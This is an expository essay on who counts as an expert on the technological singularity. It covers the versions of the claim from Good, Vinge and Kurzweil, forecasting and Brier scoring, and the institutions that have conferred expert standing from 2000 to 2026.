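# Who counts as an expert on the technological singularity, and which kinds of knowledge bear on it

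## What does the singularity claim say, and what is meant by an expert?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which machine intelligence drives technological change too fast for humans to predict or control. In a 1950s conversation that Stanislaw Ulam wrote down in 1958, the mathematician John von Neumann spoke of technology approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, credits the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge with introducing the term in its present sense in 1983. The term is now common in the press. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) argues that the singularity has not arrived because human researchers still set the agenda.

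There is no degree or professional licence in the singularity, but journalists, funders and governments still have to rely on someone's judgment about it. In *‘I was seriously wrong’*, a report for the defence news site Defense One, Croxton (2026) attributes to "experts" the view that superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than any human) could arrive as soon as the following year. Whether these people are experts depends on what they know and on which claim they are making, because "the singularity" refers to several claims.

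### Three versions of the claim

The oldest version of the claim is the intelligence explosion described by the statistician I. J. Good. He begins his essay *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), which later writers usually date to 1965, by asserting that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. In the passage that Chalmers quotes, Good defines this as a machine that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Chalmers's quotation leaves out this condition, but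 Vinge (1993) includes it in *The Coming Technological Singularity*.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, still use Good's term, applying it to AI systems that take over AI research and development. *Three types of intelligence explosion*, from the research organisation Forethought, distinguishes an explosion that needs only AI-driven improvements in software, one that also needs AI to improve chip technology, and one that needs AI to improve chip production as well. The delays differ a great deal, because a round of software improvement has to wait for a new model to be trained, whereas a round of chip production has to wait for new factories.

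Vinge instead emphasized what people can foresee. He expected technology to produce greater-than-human intelligence through computers, large networks, close links between people and computers, or biological improvement of the human mind. Progress would then so far exceed human understanding that he called the event "a point where our models must be discarded". He thought science-fiction writers had felt this first, since their most careful extrapolations now ended in something they could not describe. Rapid progress alone did not qualify as a singularity. Without superhuman intellect, Vinge wrote, the world would get only a glut of technical riches that it never properly absorbed.

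The inventor Ray Kurzweil starts from historical trends. In *The Six Epochs*, the first chapter of his book on the singularity, Kurzweil (2005) describes it as a period of change so rapid and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. His "law of accelerating returns" holds that evolution, and technology as its continuation, uses each capability it creates to produce the next. Progress therefore grows exponentially, multiplying by a constant factor in each period rather than adding a constant amount. He estimated that the rate of progress doubles every decade, which would give the twenty-first century about 20,000 years of progress at the pace of 2000. He argued that people miss this because a short stretch of an exponential curve looks straight. He gives the example of a lake whose lily pads keep doubling. The owner sees no danger when they cover less than one per cent of the surface,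 but seven doublings later they cover the whole lake.

These versions overlap, and Kurzweil borrows from the other two. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who belongs to Good's school, argued on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog (2007) that their modest forms support one another but their strong forms tend to conflict. The modest claims are that change accelerates, that minds smarter than ours would make the future very strange, and that such minds could improve themselves. The strong form of Kurzweil's view is that smooth curves let us date future technologies with fair precision. The strong form of Vinge's is that nobody can predict anything that happens after smarter-than-human minds appear. The strong form of Good's is that progress stops following the old curve altogether once machines do the work at machine speed. Extending today's trend in computer chips to 2099 therefore means rejecting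 the strong forms of both Good's view and Vinge's.

What an expert could know about the singularity depends on which version of the claim is right. If Kurzweil is right, a careful historian of technology with good data could help estimate when it will happen. If Vinge's strong version is right, experts can't know what the world will be like beyond the threshold, and a confident description of it should count against the person who gives it.

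There is also a strict mathematical sense, which Chalmers illustrates with an argument about speed. Suppose that computers double in speed for every two years of work that their designers put in, and that the designers are themselves computers of human ability. The first doubling takes two years. The designers now think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The total is

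2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years,

by the end of which speed has passed every finite limit. Chalmers accepts that physics would stop the process well before that, though possibly far above the human level. His own "core" sense is Good's explosion, with or without the race to infinity. Kurzweil's curve never reaches infinity either: he says outright that the growth rates stay finite and only look vertical to unenhanced humans. A further count, which Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, take from the researcher Anders Sandberg, runs to nine overlapping theories of the singularity.

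### Why a forecast of AGI is not a forecast of a singularity

Forecasters mostly give dates for milestones other than the singularity, the most familiar being artificial general intelligence (AGI). Fisher and Severini use the term for AI that can match or surpass human-level intelligence across a range of tasks, but say they have no very precise definition in mind. Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence* requires human performance on "most" cognitive tasks, which is a higher bar than "a range". A date for AGI means little without the forecaster's definition.

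Surveys of AI researchers often ask instead about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which is achieved when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This is stricter than most definitions of AGI because it covers every task and includes cost. Earlier surveys defined HLMI differently, so two surveys about HLMI can be asking about different things.

Transformative AI is defined by its effects. The term is associated with Holden Karnofsky, who was co-chief executive of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy when he wrote about it. His *AI Timelines* defines it as AI powerful enough to bring people into a new and qualitatively different future. A system could do that while remaining worse than people at many things, and an AGI that cost more to run than the workers it could replace might change little. It is easy to use one term in place of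 the other. Karnofsky's table of probabilities for transformative AI includes figures from a survey of AI researchers, and he acknowledges in a footnote that those figures are technically for human-level machine intelligence. He also notes that slightly different wording, put to a minority of the respondents, produced much later estimates.

None of the three milestones amounts to a singularity. Chalmers distinguishes between human-level AI, AI that exceeds the most intelligent human, and superintelligence, which he defines as being as far above the most intelligent human as that person is above a mouse. An AGI forecast concerns human-level AI. Getting from there to superintelligence takes further steps that could fail, for instance if each gain in intelligence yields a smaller gain in the next generation.

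Kurzweil dates human-level AI and the singularity separately and on different grounds. In the questions and answers that accompany *The Singularity Is Near*, he calls machines that match human intelligence "just the precursor". He expected the hardware and software for human-level AI by the end of the 2020s and the singularity in 2045. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* traces the 2045 date largely to an extrapolation of computer hardware, combined with a guess about how much machine computation would disrupt human society. If human-level AI arrived on Kurzweil's schedule, that would not settle whether his 2045 forecast was right.

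Chalmers points out that self-improvement could also, in principle, start with a system well below the human level, provided it was good at making better systems. Several recent forecasts concern this possibility. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, distinguishes AI that can fully automate AI research and development from AI that can do all digital tasks, and puts the chance of the first in 2027 at somewhat under one half. He also complains that people who compare "timelines", meaning forecasts of when AI will reach some stated level, are often talking about different levels. Two people whose dates differ by ten years may therefore hold the same view of the technology.

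### Two senses of "expert"

An expert can mean a person who has the relevant knowledge or a person whom others treat as having it. The second sense is best called expert standing. For surgeons and bridge engineers, the two mostly coincide because examinations, licences and visible failures tie reputation to competence. The singularity has no such checks, so someone may have expert standing without the relevant knowledge, or have the knowledge but no audience.

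Fisher and Severini observe that policy leaders often defer to an "AI expert community" of computer scientists, technology executives and think-tank researchers. That deference shows the community's standing, but not whether its members know what a judgement about the singularity requires. Fisher and Severini doubt that technical knowledge is enough, because much of the disagreement depends on beliefs about history and technological change. People now gain standing on the subject through different kinds of knowledge. Chan and colleagues include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped to found modern machine learning, as well as the philosopher Hilary Greaves and the economist Anton Korinek.

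The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish two kinds of expertise within the first sense. *Contributory expertise* is the ability to do the work of a field. *Interactional expertise* is the ability to discuss that work competently with the people who do it, without being able to do it. Collins acquired the second kind himself over many years among physicists who search for gravitational waves, learning to discuss their physics though he did not practise it.

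Hinton clearly has contributory expertise in AI, since he worked in the teams whose discoveries led to the AI boom of the 2010s. An example of someone with interactional expertise is a policy analyst who has spent years reading technical papers and questioning engineers. The analyst can follow a dispute over training methods and spot a weak answer, but could not train a large model. Someone who has only picked up the vocabulary from newspapers does not have interactional expertise, because practitioners would notice their lack of understanding within a few minutes.

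Both kinds of expertise are specific to a field, but the singularity claim spans several. Hinton's contributory expertise is in neural networks, the brain-inspired programs behind most current AI. The claim also involves economic growth, the history of technology and the nature of intelligence, and on those subjects a leading AI researcher may have only interactional expertise or none. Karnofsky concludes that "no obvious job or credential" makes a person an expert on when transformative AI will arrive.

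### Forecasting as a separate skill

A person may understand a field thoroughly and still be poor at predicting what will happen in it. Karnofsky treats forecasting and building advanced systems as distinct activities. Researchers who study prediction separate *domain experts*, whom they choose for knowledge of the subject, from *superforecasters*, whom they choose for proven accuracy on short-range questions in forecasting tournaments, whatever the subject.

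Serious forecasts in this area are usually probabilities. Karnofsky gave transformative AI a chance of more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. If 2036 passes without it, that will not prove him wrong, because an event with a probability a little over 10% usually does not happen. Judging such a forecaster requires many questions whose outcomes are known.

With enough forecasts, one can check whether a forecaster is calibrated, meaning that events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. The usual measure of overall accuracy is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that a company will release a new AI model before the end of the year. If it does, the score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. If it does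 not, the score is (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64, which is sixteen times as high.

Now suppose that the forecaster says 80% on ten such questions and eight of the events happen. The average score is 0.16. A bolder colleague who said 100% every time would average 0.20, and a cautious one who always said 50% would average 0.25. The scoring rule also gives people no reason to shade their opinions. If the true chance of an event is *p* and the forecaster states *q*, the expected score is

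*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)².

The first term on the right is due to chance, and no forecaster can remove it. The second term is zero only when the stated probability equals the true one.

A well-calibrated forecaster is not necessarily useful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. This forecaster's average Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.21, while one who could reliably tell wet days from dry ones would score close to zero.

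Scoring also requires the forecaster to commit to a number and everyone to agree on what happened. The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. If it does, the forecast scores about 0.42 when read as 35 per cent and 0.12 when read as 65 per cent, and people may well dispute whether a given system qualifies. Forecasts of the singularity itself are even harder to assess, because no one has a scored record on it. The available records concern nearer and smaller questions, and applying them to the singularity requires a further argument.

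How did certain people become authorities on a claim that belongs to no single discipline, and which parts of it does their knowledge bear on? When the outcomes of AI forecasts are known, have those authorities been more accurate than trained forecasters, or than extrapolation from past data? What can an outsider do when recognised experts disagree?

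## How did the first writers on the singularity gain standing?

The first writers on the singularity brought their reputations from other fields or built them outside universities. Good, Vinge, the roboticist Hans Moravec, Kurzweil, Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom shaped the debate up to 2014. They all had knowledge relevant to the claim, but none had studied how fast machines improve themselves without human help, because there were no cases to study.

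### Reputations from other fields

Good took a doctorate in mathematics at Cambridge and spent much of the Second World War at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, where he worked as a statistician with Alan Turing. There he gained early experience of electronic computing and had long conversations with Turing, who expected machines to think, but he gained no evidence that self-improving machines would set off an intelligence explosion. He later became a leading advocate of Bayesian statistics, which treats probabilities as degrees of belief and revises them in light of evidence. He published his essay on the ultraintelligent machine in *Advances in Computers*, a scholarly series.

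Vinge had a doctorate in mathematics and taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University, but the public knew him for his science fiction, which won several Hugo Awards. He presented his 1993 essay at a symposium sponsored by a NASA research centre and the Ohio Aerospace Institute. Fisher and Severini call it an influential paper "for NASA". The agency's name adds weight to the essay, but sponsoring the symposium did not mean that NASA endorsed his forecast. Vinge later became more guarded. In 1983 he had presented the singularity as inevitable, though nobody could yet predict the process that would bring it about. In the notes for his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (2005), he called it "not at all a sure thing", though still the most likely future that avoided catastrophe.

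Moravec was the closest of the early writers to everyday AI research. For his doctorate at Stanford he worked on the Stanford Cart, a robot that steered by camera and in 1979 took about five hours to cross thirty metres of cluttered room. He then built mobile robots at Carnegie Mellon University. The transcript of his 2000 talk at Stanford, *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?*, shows how he drew on this work to make forecasts. From programming robot vision, he knew roughly how much computation it took to do the work of a few hundred neurons, such as detecting an edge in an image. He scaled this up to estimate that a computer running a billion instructions per second was about equal to a guppy. He expected household robots comparable to a lizard by perhaps 2010 and to a mouse some ten years later. He expected these to be followed by robots that rehearse their actions in a simulated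 world, and finally by robots that reason, with the whole sequence taking thirty or forty years.

Moravec had direct experience of the first part of this forecast, since he had written the programs and watched the robots get stuck. He based the rest on a parallel between robot development and animal evolution, and a career in robotics is much weaker support for that.

Kurzweil studied at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and became known for electronic keyboards and a machine that read print aloud to blind people. The reading machine had to recognise letters in many typefaces, a real problem in AI, so he had contributory expertise in one part of the field. His bestselling books then made him known for his views on much larger questions. According to KurzweilAI's *Gelernter, Kurzweil debate machine consciousness* (2006), he debated the Yale computer scientist David Gelernter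 at MIT on whether people could build conscious machines, or even spiritual ones. Rodney Brooks, who directed MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, moderated. The invitation confirmed Kurzweil's standing on machine minds, but his inventions had not required him to know anything about consciousness.

### The Stanford symposium of 2000

Moravec and Kurzweil both published books in 1999 arguing that machines would overtake people within the coming century. In response, Douglas Hofstadter, a professor of cognitive science at Indiana University who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, organised a public symposium at Stanford on 1 April 2000. In *Hofstadter's Saturday, April 1st, Special*, the computing pioneer Engelbart (2000) forwarded the announcement to a mailing list. The announcement advertised "a blue-ribbon panel of experts in all the areas concerned" and said the two books were "not the works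 of crackpots", since the national press had reviewed them at the highest level, often very favourably. Such reviews are evidence of expert standing, but book reviewers had no better means than other readers of checking a forecast about robots in 2100.

The main speakers were Kurzweil, Moravec, Bill Joy and John Holland. Joy was chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, and Holland had invented genetic algorithms, programs that find solutions by imitating natural selection. The panel also included the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle, the *Wired* editor Kevin Kelly, the radio astronomer Frank Drake, and John Koza, who invented genetic programming, a related method that evolves whole programs. Most had distinguished careers, though not always in a subject close to the question. The announcement wrongly credited Moravec with founding Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute, whose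 founding director was Raj Reddy. Stanford's departments of computer science and philosophy were among the sponsors.

The audience filled the hall and an overflow room. An attendee's account, The Integrity Papers' *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?* (2000), puts it at 700 to 800 people. Hofstadter told them that he had stacked the panel with people who already took something like machine consciousness for granted, because he did not want another argument about whether it was possible. Slashdot's *Summary Of Symposium On Spiritual Machines* records that nobody on the panel seemed to doubt that intelligent machines were eventually possible, and that Hofstadter put this down partly to having invited no serious naysayers. The panel's agreement is therefore little evidence of what computer scientists in general believed at the time.

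Even so, the panel disagreed about the date. Holland did not expect intelligent machines by 2100, because software had not improved as fast as chips. He added that predictions thirty years ahead had always failed unless they had a strong theory behind them. Koza thought that evolving the equivalent of a human mind would take far more computing power than anyone had. The Integrity Papers' reporter thought Koza was the most neglected person in the room, and blamed the stir over the other panellists' publicised writings. One Slashdot reader complained that Hofstadter had picked the wrong speakers, and wanted researchers in neural networks, machine learning and robotics who had built careers on the problem without writing popular books or attracting the press.

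Hofstadter had excluded the firmest sceptics himself, but he was later concerned that mainstream scientists neither took the core ideas seriously nor offered serious arguments against them. A Psybertron blog note, *Ribo, Ribit, Robot, Rabbit, Reboot*, describes a talk in which he raised this concern, although he also doubted Kurzweil's short timescales and promises of immortality.

### The Singularity Institute and its Summits

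Yudkowsky had no earlier career to draw on. He left school in his early teens, has no degree and taught himself about AI. In 2000 he co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, with money from private donors. The investor Peter Thiel became its best-known backer. Yudkowsky published on the institute's website and on blogs, where readers rather than referees judged his arguments. In late 2008 he debated the economist Robin Hanson in a long series of blog posts about whether an AI could rapidly improve its own abilities, an event they nicknamed "foom". Yudkowsky's institute published the exchange as a book, along with a transcript of their 2011 debate in person.

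Yudkowsky publicly debated a trained economist who rejected much of his reasoning, and anyone could read both sides. Still, few readers could check claims about how software improves, and people who gather around a writer are likely to sympathize with him.

The institute also organised conferences. Fight Aging!'s *The Singularity Summit at Stanford, May 13th* names it as the "principal driving force" behind the first Singularity Summit, in May 2006. Admission was free and the hall held about 1,800, according to the event listing that michaelroyames (2006) posted in *Singularity Summit at Stanford*. Kurzweil gave the keynote. The other speakers included Hofstadter, Bostrom, Thiel, Yudkowsky, the nanotechnology writer Eric Drexler and Sebastian Thrun, the director of Stanford's AI laboratory. In *The Singularity Summit*, the blogger nemorathwald (2006) listed Yudkowsky as "Director and Research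 Fellow" of the Singularity Institute. His title came from an organisation he had helped to found, but on a programme it looked much like a university post. The blogger admitted not having heard of some of the speakers, and called them "Guests of Honor", the phrase that science-fiction conventions use.

Thrun's appearance shows how a respected researcher can add authority to a claim while saying little about it. In Science and Reason's *Is the singularity near?* (2006), an attendee recalls that Thrun had little to say about the singularity and mostly described Stanley, the driverless car with which his laboratory had won a desert race organised by the US military's research agency. The attendee thought Kurzweil was perhaps the most rigorous speaker apart from Thrun, but found little science in Kurzweil's ideas and agreed with Hofstadter that the subject needed far more rigorous discussion.

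By 2009 the Summits were drawing investors. Forbes (2009) described two London hedge fund managers who had flown in for the weekend because they considered the singularity vital to their long-term investments. The same article quotes Ariel Rabkin, a Berkeley doctoral student in computer science who had not attended, as saying that AI comparable to humans was "really hard" and nowhere close. He doubted that many technical people took the singularity seriously. One student's impression is weak evidence of what a profession thinks, but it fits what more senior people were saying. The organisers also invited critics. In Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick*, the science writer John Horgan calls the 2008 Summit "a revival meeting for the faithful" and recalls debating Kurzweil there.

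Horgan also contributed to the June 2008 special report on the singularity in *IEEE Spectrum*, the magazine of the world's largest professional body for electrical engineers. The editors gave space to Vinge and Hanson as well as to many sceptics, and printed a who's who of people with views on the subject. Engineers could now read about the singularity in their own professional magazine and see whose opinions its editors thought worth knowing.

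### The AI profession draws a line

Most AI researchers had ignored this early writing on the singularity. Ben Goertzel, an AI developer sympathetic to Kurzweil, wrote in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 2007 that the great majority of researchers in universities and industry remained "deeply skeptical" of Kurzweil's kind of optimism. Fisher and Severini quote this as evidence of an academic bias against very long historical perspectives. But people who struggled every day to make programs recognise objects may simply have had good reason to doubt that human-level AI was near.

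The sociologist Thomas Gieryn's idea of *boundary-work* helps explain what the profession did next. He introduced the term in 1983 for scientists' efforts to define who may speak for science. They pick out certain features of their methods, training or values and use them to exclude rivals. Gieryn observed that the features they choose depend on the rival. The Victorian physicist John Tyndall, for example, described science as practical and based on observation when he competed with the clergy for public authority, but as theoretical and disinterested when he competed with engineers. In Gieryn's account, scientists do boundary-work to extend their authority, keep competitors out, or protect their research from outside control.

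In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), commissioned a panel on the long-term future of AI. According to the terms of reference in AAAI's *Report from the Panel Chairs*, the panel was to address the "myths and potential realities" of anxieties about AI among the public and scientists. Horvitz chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including the chairs. Among them were Thrun, the machine-learning researchers Andrew Ng and Tom Mitchell, and Margaret Boden, who had long written about AI and the mind. None of the six writers took part.

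After months of discussion, the panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had met in 1975 to discuss the risks of altering genes. Besides the group on long-term outcomes, there were groups on short-term problems, such as privacy and criminal uses of AI, and on ethics and law. The interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009), describes "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and a large-scale loss of control. The long-term group suggested telling the public that such outcomes were unlikely and explaining why scientists felt comfortable. It also wanted to turn attention back to shorter-term challenges.

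The report contains clear examples of boundary-work. Horvitz and Selman present the panellists as leading researchers known for their contributions to AI. They set lay people, science-fiction writers and futurists apart from this group, and discuss Kurzweil's singularity alongside popular novels and films about robots out of control. Some panellists felt that "non-experts" had created a sense of urgency, and the report gives Kurzweil's book and a forthcoming film of the same title as its example. This division is hard to justify by training. Kurzweil had built commercial pattern-recognition systems, and Vinge had taught computer science. Moravec had done decades of robotics research and would have met the panel's own description of an expert.

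The panel could still be right despite its boundary-work, but the interim report contains few reasons for its conclusion. The closest it comes to one is that AI researchers themselves found progress somewhat disappointing. That is a reason to expect human-level AI later, but it has little bearing on Good's argument about what would follow. Some panellists also asked for research to define "intelligence explosion" better and to separate its possible forms, so the panel had judged unlikely something that some of its own members thought poorly defined. In July 2009, shortly before the interim report appeared, *The New York Times* covered the meeting under the headline "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man", which gave readers nearly the opposite impression.

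In *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalls that warnings about risk had come from outside AI and had seemed too alarmist. Five years later, he writes, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machine perception was finally starting to work. On this account, results from the researchers' own laboratories changed their minds, and the early writers' arguments did little to persuade them. *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014) traces the long-running Stanford project of that name, which studies AI and society, back to the panel.

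### Into the universities

Philosophers gave the subject an academic literature, beginning with a talk by Chalmers at the 2009 Summit. He already had an international reputation for his work on consciousness. The New Atlantis (2009) reported that Kurzweil disputed much of the talk, though not very successfully, and dismissed some of Chalmers's questions as unimportant. The next year Chalmers published his paper in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*. It broke the case for a singularity into premises, so each critic could say which one to reject. In 2012 the journal printed a large set of commentaries by Hanson, philosophers such as Daniel Dennett, and AI researchers such as Drew McDermott and Jürgen Schmidhuber, followed by a reply from Chalmers.

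The scholarly volume *Singularity Hypotheses* also appeared in 2012. Its editors reprinted the AAAI findings, *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs* (Horvitz and Selman 2012), alongside chapters by defenders and critics of the singularity, an idea the report had tried to keep at a distance. In one chapter, the logician Selmer Bringsjord and his co-authors argued that belief in the singularity rests on faith.

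Bostrom gained the most from this change. He had studied philosophy, physics and computational neuroscience, took a doctorate in philosophy at the London School of Economics, and in 2005 became the first director of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In *Superintelligence* (2014) he distanced himself from the arguments of Vinge and Kurzweil and relied on surveys of experts for his dates. He had the backing of an academic post and a university press, and he drew on the authority of the researchers who had answered the surveys. Fisher and Severini record that the book became a bestseller and that Sam Altman, Bill Gates, Elon Musk and Thiel endorsed it. These men were famous for building and funding technology companies, and their praise brought the book to people who did not read philosophy journals. Their praise was not independent confirmation of the argument, since Thiel had spoken at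 the first Summit and given money to Yudkowsky's institute.

Fisher and Severini partly blame universities for the weaknesses of singularity writing. They argue that the disciplines best placed to study long-run technological change often dismissed such questions, especially when people from the technology industry raised them, so the debate went on without the rigour of academic discussion and publication. The dates lend them some support, since 45 years passed between Good's essay and the paper that set off the first large exchange among philosophers. But academics did not exclude the subject entirely. Good published in a scholarly series, Stanford departments sponsored the symposium of 2000, and a leading AI journal printed Goertzel's defence. Several of the writers also preferred bestsellers and blogs, which reached more people and required no referee's approval. Academic reviewers could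 have pressed them much earlier to define their terms and separate their claims, but the evidence would still have been missing, because no machine had yet begun to improve itself in the way Good described.

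## Who confers expert standing now?

By 2015 philosophers had built an academic literature on the singularity, but studying it was still not a profession. People who speak with authority on transformative AI have since gained their standing from prize committees, open letters, company boards, funders, forecasting organisations and governments. Each selects for something different, and very few check whether a person's past predictions came true. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has gained standing from several of these sources.

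### Scientific prizes

In March 2019 the Association for Computing Machinery gave its 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, to Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun for work that made neural networks a central part of computing. Fisher and Severini note that Hinton was already the most cited researcher in computer and cognitive science when he left Google in May 2023 over his fears about AI. He shared the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024.

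These honours are good evidence of contributory expertise in neural networks, because the committees judged results that other researchers had tested and built on for years. The committees did not ask the winners when machines would match people or what would happen next. The three Turing Award winners give incompatible answers to those questions, so the award does not prove good judgement about the future. Hinton and Bengio fear that people could lose control of AI systems more capable than themselves. LeCun dismisses that fear and argues that large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, will not lead to human-level intelligence.

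Fisher and Severini report Hinton's view that optimists and pessimists about AI differ in disposition and mood, rather than in technical knowledge, and that he worries because he is "mildly depressed". A remark in an interview is hardly a full account of his reasons, but it gives outsiders little reason to think that a better understanding of neural networks would settle the disagreement.

Prizes also give sceptics expert standing. The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu, who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics for research on how institutions affect prosperity, has told readers not to believe the "AI hype". He limited his estimate of AI's economic effects to the next ten years because he distrusted longer forecasts. Growth economics is more relevant to AI's economic effects than neural network research is to the fate of humanity, but his prize committee had not examined his predictions about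 AI either.

### Signed statements

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". Hinton, Bengio and LeCun signed it, as did Horvitz and Selman, whose AAAI panel had been very doubtful about an intelligence explosion six years earlier. The letter asked only for research, which people could want for different reasons.

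In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a much more alarming statement, a single 22-word sentence calling for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed, as did Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, but LeCun did not. The statement gives no date, probability or explanation of how extinction would happen, so people could sign it whether they expected superintelligence within five years or thought it a remote possibility worth guarding against.

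Less than two weeks later António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, cited the warning when he proposed steps towards global governance of AI. Fisher and Severini quote him telling reporters that "scientists and experts" had declared AI an existential threat "on par with the risk of nuclear war". That goes further than the warning, which had listed AI alongside nuclear war as a priority without implying that the two risks were equally large. Fisher and Severini mainly object that Guterres presented the warning as the uniform view of experts, when experts disagreed about the danger and about whether AI would transform society at all.

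Like Guterres, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the warning, in a speech to the European Parliament, according to *AI going rogue* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026), a review of the assumptions behind claims of existential risk from AI. About a year later, Bengio became chair of one of the working groups on the Commission's code of practice for AI.

A list of signatures shows who endorses a statement, but not how many people the organisers approached, how many refused, or what people who never heard of it think, so it cannot replace a survey. Its influence comes from the best-known names, and people lower down the list benefit from appearing beside them. Campaigners still use such lists, most recently for the "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026.

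### Company leaders and the press

The Associated Press reported that Altman and Amodei briefed the UN Security Council on AI in September 2026. The council had already heard from a company speaker at its first meeting on AI, in July 2023, when Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, both spoke.

Boards appoint chief executives to run companies, and investors judge them largely on growth, so neither needs to ask whether a chief executive has been right about the long-term future. Governments have another reason to listen to chief executives because, as Fisher and Severini point out, governments cannot regulate AI effectively without the leading companies' cooperation. A diplomat may want to hear from Altman because he can speed up or slow down a project, whatever the quality of his forecasts. Executives also have private knowledge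 of unreleased systems and a commercial interest in what others believe about them.

Some executives also hold academic posts. In early 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind, was both chief executive of Microsoft AI and a senior fellow at Harvard's Belfer Center. Fisher and Severini call him the closest thing big technology companies have to a "CEO-scholar". They find his book *The Coming Wave* more academic in tone than earlier writing on the singularity, but with much the same belief in unstoppable exponential growth.

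Journalists strengthen the position of company leaders by quoting them. The most cited count is by Brennen, Howard and Nielsen of the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, who examined eight months of AI coverage in six British news outlets in 2018. Nearly 60% of the articles centred on an industry product, announcement or initiative. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities, and about 12% of the articles mentioned Elon Musk. The count is old and covers all AI news, including stories about gadgets, for which a company spokesman is a natural source. Nielsen returned to the research in 2024, after ChatGPT had made AI a major news story, and still concluded that industry sources tended to lead the coverage and that reporters often took those sources' claims about what AI would be able to do at face value.

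The public has few ways to correct for this. According to studies that Fisher and Severini cite, most people poorly understand how AI works and rely on metaphors and on cues from prominent figures. They can then mistake frequent quotation for a sign of expertise, and the next reporter has a reason to call the same person.

### Funders and a shared community

A researcher can also gain standing inside a community before being known outside it, and philanthropic money has been important to this. After the open letter of 2015, Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million, and the institute used part of it for grants to 37 research teams. Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky's organisation, later became a much larger funder. In 2022 the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried funded the field through the FTX Future Fund.

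*Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues at Princeton's centre for information technology policy, is the most detailed account of this community. It examines how people concerned with extreme risks from AI form and maintain a community through their social, intellectual and organisational habits. The study covers web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which proposes a code of conduct for the field, describes the work as an ethnography, a study based on close observation of how a group behaves.

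Ahmed and colleagues begin with an imaginary computer science student whose path, they say, is close to a real one. The student worries about the ethics of AI, joins a university group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, follows online debates about the future of humanity, and takes a job building language models at a technology company. In the evenings the student reads safety papers on the same forums. By then the community that guided the student's career is also influencing journalists and policymakers.

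They conclude that several overlapping groups have merged into one "epistemic community", with shared values and methods of producing knowledge. These groups include followers of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and of longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the distant future. The community's research attracts newcomers, who then produce more research. Its members have spread through technology companies, universities and policy organisations, so their ideas can enter public debate by several routes. If a company researcher, a think-tank analyst and a professor agree about AI risk, they may therefore have reached their views less independently than one would expect from their job titles.

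A prize competition can make a funder's opinion the standard of merit. In September 2022 the Future Fund offered awards of up to $1.5 million for work that substantially changed its estimates of when advanced AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be. An entrant could in principle win by persuading the fund of something false. The fund dissolved after FTX went bankrupt that November, but Ahmed and colleagues found that the community continued after losing its donor.

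The study is good evidence of how members gain influence, but it has little bearing on whether they are right. It deliberately excluded parallel groups, including the "AI ethics" researchers who focus on harms AI already causes. Without a comparison, nobody can say whether AI safety is more closed than, for instance, macroeconomics, where people also read the same books and recommend one another for jobs. Because the community relies heavily on trust and reputation, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* recommends that researchers publish the materials behind their claims and disclose the results of attempts to break their systems, so that outsiders can challenge those claims.

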